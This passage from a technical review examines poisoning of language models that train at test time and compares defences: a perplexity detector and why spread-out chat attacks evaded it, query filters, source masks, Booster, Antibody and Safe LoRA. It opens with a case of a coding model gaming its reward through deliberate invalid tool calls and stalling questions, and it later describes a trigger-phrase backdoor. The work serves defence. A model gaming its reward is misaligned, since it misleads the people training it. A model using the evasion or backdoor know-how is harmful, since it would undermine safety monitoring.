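Cursor's experience shows that a model can learn unwanted behaviour from logs even without an attacker. The training software originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer began to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It later started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and the rate of edits fell until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

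An attacker would have to influence the reward as well as the text, and would compete with much other data. A conversation of 128,000 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a billion-token cycle. Even that small a share could have an effect, because evidence from pretraining suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

### Whether ordinary use washes the change out

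By the first-order rule, later training on unrelated text may do little to undo an injected change. Some optimizers shrink the trained weights slightly at every step, but too slowly to matter here. The chat service of Feng and colleagues uses one of these, AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.00005. At a common shrinkage setting of 0.01, shrinkage alone would take about 700,000 steps to halve an adapter's effect. Deliberately pulling the weights back towards their original values works faster. If each update removes 1% of the accumulated change, half of an injection is gone after 69 updates, but so is half of the useful change the model had accumulated before the injection.

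Later harmless training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but not dependably. After training on the science task, Gemma lost 24 points on the bank statements it had just learned to classify, while Qwen lost nothing. This forgetting isn't limited to what the model learned from the attacker, and it could also weaken safety training.

The poisoned image classifiers that recovered did so after training on hundreds of unpoisoned images with the same kind of damage as the test images. The closest evidence on language models is Feng and colleagues' reversed-order test, which put the harmless queries last. Updates still raised ASR@10 by 3 to 15 points, depending on the model, compared with 16 to 31 in the original order. The harmless queries could have partly undone the earlier updates, but reversing the conversation could also explain the smaller increase, and only a few harmless queries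 came at the end.

A proper test would inject a change, continue training on ordinary traffic and measure the attack success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a language model that trains at test time.

### Rolling back to earlier weights

If a service keeps its adapters separate, the operator can undo an injected change by deleting the affected adapter or loading an older copy of it. If the weights are merged or shared, the operator has to work out when the injection happened and restore a complete version of the weights saved before then.

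Baseten's records link every answer to the model version that produced it and to the training run behind that version. Baseten also sends some traffic to the old version until the new one has proved better. Comparing the two versions would catch a general decline in quality, but probably not a change that appears only when someone asks about one subject.

If an attack is discovered after two weeks, rolling back to the last clean version would discard two weeks of legitimate improvement, or 67 versions at one release every five hours. The operator could instead remove the attacker's sessions from the logs and retrain on the rest. But poisoned versions of the model wrote the replies in those logs, so retraining on them could bring the behaviour back. Jackson and colleagues also prefer to train each version on its own recent output rather than on old logs, because older data makes training harder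 and increases the risk of over-optimizing the reward.

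## Screening the text and monitoring the update

Rolling back an injected weight change also discards any useful learning that came after it, so a provider will want to catch the change early. The provider can screen each text before training on it, or train first and examine the new weights before the model answers with them. Screening requires predicting what training on a text will do. Examining the weights measures the effect directly and can work even when the text looks harmless, but the provider has to know which effect to measure.

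### A detector based on perplexity

Antonelli and colleagues built a detector that uses the weights before and after an update and ignores the training text. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with a short reference answer. It computes the perplexity (PPL) of every answer twice, with the old weights θ and the new weights θ′. For question qᵢ and answer aᵢ, the drop is

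Dᵢ = PPL(aᵢ given qᵢ; θ) − PPL(aᵢ given qᵢ; θ′)

A positive drop means that the update made the harmful answer more likely. The detector then divides the average drop by the spread of the drops:

d = (mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

It flags the update if d exceeds a threshold. Each model needs its own threshold, and for the four tested models the thresholds ranged from 0.56 for Llama3 8B to 0.91 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

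Each update in the test consisted of five LoRA steps on a few examples. Harmful updates used harmful requests paired with the openings of compliant replies, and harmless ones used ordinary instructions or mathematics problems. Antonelli and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the updates and tested the detector on the other half, about 50 harmful and 50 harmless per model. The detector flagged every harmful update and at most one harmless update per model (2%). The sample is small, so even where the detector raised no false alarms in 50 updates, its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 6%.

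The test also favored the detector, because the attack trained the model on almost exactly what the detector measures. The detector's reference answers came from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, where they are short openings that agree to the request, and the attacker's examples had the same form. Antonelli and colleagues did not report results for updates on the prompt alone or test adaptive attacks. They expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the reference set could evade the detector.

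### Why it missed attacks spread over a session

Feng and colleagues tested the detector on their chat service, using Qwen3-8B. They ran the 100 attack sessions and 400 harmless ones, each made from the first twelve user messages of a conversation in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. One version of the test compared the original weights with the weights after all eleven updates. Another scored each update separately and used the highest score for the session.

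| What the detector compares | Threshold | Attack sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the session | 0.770 (published) | 0% | 0% |
| Start and end of the session | 0.736 (recalibrated) | 0% | 0% |
| Each update, highest score | 0.770 (published) | 80% | 81% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.363 (recalibrated) | 0% | 0% |
| Each update, highest score | 1.162 (recalibrated, more false alarms allowed) | 8% | 3.5% |

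Comparing the start of each session with its end missed every attack, including the 73 that succeeded. Feng and colleagues recalibrated the threshold on half of the sessions, but no threshold caught any attack, even when they allowed false alarms on 10% of the harmless sessions. So more than a tenth of those harmless sessions must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring attack.

Antonelli and colleagues reason that an attack of this kind by definition lowers perplexity on harmful answers. It lowers perplexity on the answer the attacker wants, but not necessarily on the answers in the reference set. Their own attack weakened refusals across nearly all categories of harm, while the adapters in the chat sessions mostly affected the one request the attacker had prepared.

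This difference is decisive under the formula, as an invented example shows. Three reference answers have perplexities of 10, 20 and 30 before the update.

| Effect of the update | Drops | Mean | Standard deviation | Score d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every perplexity falls by 1% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Every perplexity halves | 5, 10, 15 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the last one halves | 0, 0, 15 | 5 | 8.7 | 0.58 |

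The detector scores a large change to one answer far lower than a tiny change to all of them. With 100 reference answers, a drop in just one gives a score of 0.1, however large the drop. The attack sessions covered all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which Feng and colleagues also used for their reference set. Each session's own request was therefore among the references, and the detector still missed the change.

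The false alarms on single updates may also occur because the score doesn't measure the size of a shift, and one step on ordinary text could shift every reference answer slightly in the same direction. Another cause, according to Feng and colleagues, is that taking the highest of eleven scores gives a harmless session eleven chances to cross the threshold. If each update had an independent 14% chance of crossing it, 81% of sessions would be flagged.

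A provider could instead pair the request it is about to answer with an opening that agrees to it, measure the drop for that pair, and judge that drop separately from the rest. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Screening incoming queries

Screening the text worked much better on the same attack. Feng and colleagues checked each of the first eleven queries separately with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an Alibaba model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. They ended the session at the first query labelled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request, on average at query 6.56.

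By that point the service had already trained on five or six earlier queries. Those updates do no further harm if the service deletes the adapter along with the session, but a service that only skipped the flagged query would keep them. The earlier queries come from the milder part of the conversation, and Feng and colleagues did not measure the effect of training on them separately.

The attacker in this test did not try to evade the filter, and the queries became openly harmful, which is what the filter screens for. An attacker who toned them down might evade it, but would probably benefit less from training. In the same experiments, updates did not consistently help two other attacks whose earlier queries avoided openly harmful requests.

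### False alarms

Feng and colleagues tested their 400 harmless sessions only on the perplexity detector and did not report how often the filter flags harmless sessions. Without that figure, the filter's 100% detection rate is hard to interpret, since a filter that flagged everything would also achieve it.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests the filter on single prompts. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The 8-billion-parameter version has a strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Each mode averages about 86 out of 100 on seven English test sets. The report also gives an average of 90.0, but that uses the better mode for each test set, and a provider has to choose one mode.

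Ordinary traffic gives a better estimate of how often filters block harmless queries. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, reports that its versions blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of real harmless text queries, and that both versions of Qwen3Guard in the comparison blocked more. If a filter had an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmless query, it would end 43% of harmless sessions within eleven queries. False alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share.

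Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones go unanswered more often. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 26% of such prompts went unanswered when the model had an 8-billion-parameter filter, compared with 8% when it had no protection. A nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a poisoning could often get no answer.

A false alarm does much less harm if the service answers the flagged query as usual but doesn't train on it. The model misses one update, and the user may never notice. A provider can therefore filter its training data more strictly than its conversations, though a harmful query would still enter the context and could influence later answers in that conversation.

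### Text that a harm filter can miss

Harmless text can also weaken refusals. Some ordinary fine-tuning examples do this, and so did harmless instructions in majority-vote training. In the chat experiment, harmless queries about the attacker's topic had this effect on one of the four models. None of this text contains anything for a content-only filter to block.

Attackers may also want something other than a harmful answer. Qwen3Guard's categories include violence, crime, self-harm, personal data, copyright and attempts to override a model's instructions. A page that falsely reports a dishwasher recall fits none of them, but a model trained on it could mislead the next customer who asks. Checks on form are even weaker. Harmful text passed the numeric-answer filter when it was attached to a correct number.

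Retraining a filter on the attacks it encounters brings a further risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison those examples so that the filter blocks harmless text or misses harmful text.

### Training only on trusted sources

A provider can also decide by source. The service might train on text from the operator and the user, while web pages and tool outputs serve only as context. The training software can enforce this with a mask on the loss:

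ℓ = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 1 for a token from a trusted source and 0 for any other. The mask stops the model from learning to predict untrusted tokens, but they still affect the gradient because the model uses them as context when it predicts the trusted tokens that follow. To prevent that, the service has to leave untrusted text out of the training input, as the chat service of Feng and colleagues does with the earlier conversation.

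Such a rule protects users from poisoned pages, but it doesn't stop a user from attacking the model through their own queries unless the service also stops training on users' text.

Screening the text can reduce learning only slightly. Wang and colleagues trained agents during household tasks on one of three kinds of text: the agent's own reasoning and actions, the environment's latest response, or the model's summary of progress. The table shows the share of tasks completed when training gave less weight to repeated phrases.

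| Training text | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 22.4% | 50.7% |
| Agent's own text | 3.6% | 24.3% | 55.7% |
| Environment's response | 4.5% | 25.0% | 55.5% |
| Summary | 4.8% | 26.7% | 54.3% |

Training on the agent's own text instead of the environment's responses changed success by less than one point on every model, which is within measurement uncertainty. A ban on training on tool outputs would therefore have had almost no effect on these agents' success.

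But the agent writes its reasoning and summaries after reading the tool outputs, so an attacker's claim can reappear in them. A stricter rule would treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that if every output inherits the labels of all its inputs, soon everything carries every label and the labels become useless. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived text could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Scoring stored notes by their source involves a similar trade-off, since Wu and colleagues found that penalizing suspected harm too heavily made their agent discard useful memories.

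Under the strictest rule, the agents in the table would not train at all, and their success rates would be three to five points lower than with the best source. Whether the context can make up the difference depends on what it contains. When Wang and colleagues put the summaries in the context of Qwen3.5-9B instead of training on them, the success rate was 49.3%, slightly lower than with no summaries. The agent already had the full history in its context, so the summaries took up space and added little new information.

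Most of the improvement in Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent came from giving it whole attempts from earlier tasks, which it would otherwise not have seen. Training without these attempts raised success by only 8.2 points. Without training, the agent lost caution, among other things. With past attempts in its context, it increasingly submitted database queries without trying them out first, and training on rewards got it to test them again.

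Exceptions can reduce what a model loses by not training on untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes endorsement, in which a policy lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose. For example, an operator might approve a software library's documentation for training and use the rest of the web only as context.

Source rules would most impair models that rely on their weights as memory, such as TTT-E2E. If the service kept a long web page out of the fast weights, the model would lose most of the page once it left the attention window.

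## Adapting the defences of fine-tuning services

A provider that never trains on untrusted text loses whatever the model could have learned from it. The provider can instead train on the text but limit how much the training can change the model's refusals. Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data have the same problem, because a customer's dataset is also untrusted input. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences for these services. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of them on a language model that trains at test time.

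### What a few examples can do

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's refusals, a problem now called harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. The table shows how many of 330 harmful requests got an answer with the highest harm score.

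| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten harmless examples that teach obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The attack in the top row cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the ten obedience examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions generally did more damage with higher learning rates and smaller batches, which matters for a service that takes one step per message.

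Larger models are no safer. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 64 harmful examples and scored their answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone with a harmful request. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83. They also ran nine kinds of attack on 21 smaller open models. Five of those models included a published defence. On every model, at least one attack reached 0.74 or more while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth.

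The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before the customer's fine-tuning, during it or afterwards.

### Before release

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a term to safety training that makes later harmful training less effective:

minimise f(W) + λ[h(W) − h(W − α∇h(W)/‖∇h(W)‖)]

Here f is the loss on refusals of harmful requests and h is the loss on harmful answers. The bracketed term is how much one simulated harmful step of length α would lower h, and λ sets how strongly training penalises that reduction. Each training step needs three gradient computations, but the developer does this training only once.

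For a short step, the bracket is about α‖∇h(W)‖, so Booster in effect shrinks the gradient of harmful answers. This could help at test time too. The inner product in the first-order rule can't exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths, so if a harmful answer has a short gradient, a small step on any text will hardly affect it, including a step on a bare prompt with no reply. But h averages over many answers, and a short average gradient doesn't guarantee a short gradient for each one.

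Other methods in this group differ in what they simulate. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations while training it to refuse. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) simulates a multi-step attack and trains the model to resist it. A few methods aim to make harmful training also ruin the model's general abilities.

These defences hold up poorly against a long attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) tested six of them on four open models, fine-tuning each model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, and the undefended one scored 0.528. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but before the attack that model answered 42.5%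 of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. *Safety Anchor* (2026) also found that some defences failed by the fifth pass through the data, and reports that its own method lasted for 50 passes.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that the developer finalises the defence before release, after which anyone with the weights can train for as long as they like. Their experiment provides little evidence about updates of one to ten steps, because the learning rate was still rising from zero during the first 337 steps.

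TamperBench includes a weaker attack that comes closer, in which the attacker had only 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against it. Tuning Booster lowered the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same defences failed against the full-strength attack, with harm scores of 0.82 or higher. They also reduced the models' abilities somewhat; for example, the tuned Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the knowledge test by eight points.

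These results suggest that a defence that fails against thousands of training steps can still be useful against a few dozen. But an attacker in their own chat session can make all of the training text harmful, not just 2% of it.

### During fine-tuning

A provider that runs the training can also change the updates. Lisa, for example, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety examples, and penalises weights that drift too far.

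Antibody, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, gives less weight to examples that the model would rather refuse. For a request x with the customer's reply y, it computes

r = log p(y given x) − log p(refusal given x)

and gives example i in a batch the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The sum runs over the batch, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, two examples that score 2 and −3 get weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the second has almost no effect.

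This only works while the model still recognises harmful requests, so Antibody also changes the safety training done before fine-tuning. It adds a loss term much like Booster's, then simulates a training step on harmful data and trains the resulting model to refuse harmful requests.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 800 mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples for about 1,250 steps. They also trained it on 700 examples based on general instructions. To compute the harmful score, they gave the model 699 harmful prompts and measured the share of its answers that a moderation model flagged.

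| Defence | Harmful score, mathematics | Task accuracy, mathematics | Harmful score, instructions | Task score, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% | 39.5% | 61.4% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 36.9% | 65.2% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 57.6% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 58.1% |

On mathematics, the Booster-like term alone reduced the harmful score to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and training the shifted model to refuse reduced it to 1.2%. Antibody kept the score under 10% for up to 100 passes through the data, but its protection weakened noticeably at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the usual setting.

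The instruction results matter more for a chat service, because its traffic looks more like general instructions than mathematics problems. Antibody did much worse on instructions than on mathematics, and worse than Lisa. This could be because harmful requests resemble ordinary instructions, or because the instruction run made five times as many passes through its data. The instruction results also come from a single run, while the mathematics figures are averages of three.

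### After fine-tuning

*Surgery* (2026) describes the third group as methods that restore a model's safety by altering its weights or internal representations. Safe LoRA does this by projecting the trained adapter onto a "safe subspace", a set of directions that it finds by comparing the model's weights before and after safety training. If ΔW is the adapter's change to a weight matrix and P is the projection, the repaired change is

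ΔW′ = PΔW

For example, projecting the change (3, 4) onto the safe direction (1, 0) gives a repaired change of (3, 0). The projection removes everything outside the safe directions, including anything useful. Another method, Antidote, scores each weight by its importance to harmful answers and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.

TamperBench and the study by Zloczower and colleagues exclude repair methods because someone who holds the weights can skip the repair. A provider that runs the model itself can enforce the repair, but may not know when the model needs it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger phrase and on refusals of requests that didn't. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests without the trigger, but to 63.3% of requests with it.

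### Which assumptions still hold

Test-time training differs from a fine-tuning service in several ways that affect these defences.

| | Fine-tuning service | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A finished dataset | A stream, which an attacker can adjust after each reply |
| Time for checks | Minutes or hours | Often well under a second |
| Training text | Requests with replies | Often raw text with no reply |
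| Who uses the result | The customer who supplied the data | One user, or everyone who shares the weights |
| Gradient steps | Often hundreds or thousands | From one to about a hundred per answer or session |

Defences applied before a model's release are the easiest to adapt, because they need no labelled replies and add no delay during use. Their main weakness is that an attacker who trains for long enough can undo them. This matters less here because the provider sets the number of steps and the learning rate. But if the service keeps its updates across sessions, the steps add up and the attacker again has a long time to train.

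The choice of optimizer also matters. Adam rescales its steps, so shrinking the gradient of harmful training text would not make the first step smaller, though a small gradient for the harmful *answer* would still help.

Self-destruction is poorly suited to test-time training. In a fine-tuning service, the customer who supplied the harmful data gets the ruined model. If a model trains on web pages at test time, a hostile page could ruin it for a user who only asked for a summary, and a shared adapter could spread the damage to every user who shares it.

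**Defences during fine-tuning** lose more of their effect. Antibody weights the examples in each batch so that the weights sum to one. If a service takes one step per message, the only message in the batch gets a weight of 1, however harmful it is. Antibody also has no reply to score in the chat service of Feng and colleagues. If a service trained on its own replies, Antibody could score them, but it would tend to give a harmful reply a high score because the model has just written it.

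A provider could instead measure how likely the model is to refuse a query and skip the update if that probability exceeds a limit. This needs neither a batch nor a labelled reply, but it would miss the early, mild queries of an escalating attack and become less effective as the model's refusals weakened. Lisa's two parts, safety examples and a penalty on drift, need no replies from the user and could work on a stream.

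**Repair methods** can handle raw text, because a projection uses only the weights. The repair has to happen before the model answers, and it may be fast enough. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the provider can multiply the projection matrix P by the adapter's thin matrix B, which takes about as much computation as passing 16 tokens through the original matrix. Storing a full-size projection for every matrix would take about as much memory as the model, so the provider would probably need a compressed form. It is unknown whether the small updates that weaken refusals fall outside the safe subspace.

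### Adding safety examples to every update

Suppose a chat service trains an adapter on a 100-token query. Reading the text takes about one unit of computation per token, and computing the adapter's gradient takes about one more, so the query's gradient takes about 200 units in total. Adding a safety batch of the same size, made up of harmful requests paired with refusals, doubles this to about 400.

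The total compute rises by a smaller proportion. If the service also uses 100 units to read the query to answer it and 500 to write the reply, the whole turn goes from 800 to 1,000 units, an increase of 25%. Counting the earlier conversation would make the percentage smaller. The service could also run the update while the user reads the answer. A model like TTT-E2E can't do this, because it has to finish each update before reading more text. Giving it 128 safety tokens for every 1,024 tokens of text would increase the gradient work by an eighth instead of doubling it.

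Results from fine-tuning suggest that safety examples help a lot but don't fully restore refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 50 refusal examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 26.4%. Adding 100 cut it only slightly further, to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before any fine-tuning.

A provider could also add the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the user's. Nguyen and colleagues use a formula of this kind to balance two goals in safety training. Applied to a test-time update with gradient g and safety gradient s, it gives

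g′ = g + max(0, (a − ⟨g, s⟩)/‖s‖²) · s

where a is the least progress on safety that the provider will accept. Take a = 0, g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2). The inner product is −2, so a step along g would make refusals less likely. The formula adds half of s and gives (3, 0), which keeps the rest of the update. If the two gradients don't conflict, the update stays as it was. The provider still has to compute s each time, unless it reuses an old value, which becomes less accurate as the weights move.

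General safety examples might miss a narrow attack, just as the perplexity detector missed the chat attacks because it averaged over 100 harmful questions. Choosing safety examples on the same topic as the user's query might work better, but could make the model refuse harmless questions about that topic.

### Safety in the starting weights

When Tandon and colleagues meta-learn TTT-E2E's starting weights W₀, they minimise only the next-token loss on each training text X, written L(W₀; X). A developer could add a safety term:

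L(W₀; X) + μ · [−log p(refusal given a harmful request; Wₖ)]

Here Wₖ is the set of weights after k updates on X, and μ sets the importance of safety. Because Wₖ depends on W₀, the outer loop would search for starting weights that leave the model still able to refuse after the updates. Some of the training texts would have to be hostile, such as escalating conversations or pages with planted examples.

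Antonelli and colleagues call for safety training that takes test-time updates into account, but no published study appears to have tested an objective like this one. The closest evidence is Antibody's last component, which trains the model to refuse after one simulated harmful training step. This component cut the harmful score from 4.4% to 1.2%. However, the simulated step trains on harmful answers, and Antibody does not differentiate through it as TTT-E2E's outer loop would.

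Such training might only delay harmful compliance. In the earlier two-weight model, one harmful step raised the probability of compliance from 11.9% to 24.6%. To keep it at 11.9% after that step, the developer could lower the request's starting score from −2 to −2.95, where the probability is 5.0%. A second harmful step would then raise it to 24.6%, one step later than with the original starting score.

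A full language model has more options because the outer loop also trains the weights that stay frozen during use. This training might store refusal behaviour in the frozen weights, which test-time updates can't overwrite. But TTT-E2E's fast weights are in the last quarter of the model, so they could still change the output even if the earlier frozen layers favoured a refusal.

The added computation could be modest, since the outer loop already simulates the updates. It would mainly have to score some refusals at the end and process any extra hostile texts. Loss of ability could be a bigger problem. Hossain and colleagues found that a published Llama-3-8B model with TAR, which also trains against simulated attacks, scored about 18% on the knowledge test, while the original model scored about 45%.

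Unlike a developer who releases open weights, a provider can simulate as many updates as its service will allow. If the outer loop covers 128 updates and the service resets the weights after 128, an attacker cannot train the model for more updates than were simulated, but can still write text unlike anything in the model's training. Without resets, the updates would eventually outnumber those in the simulation.
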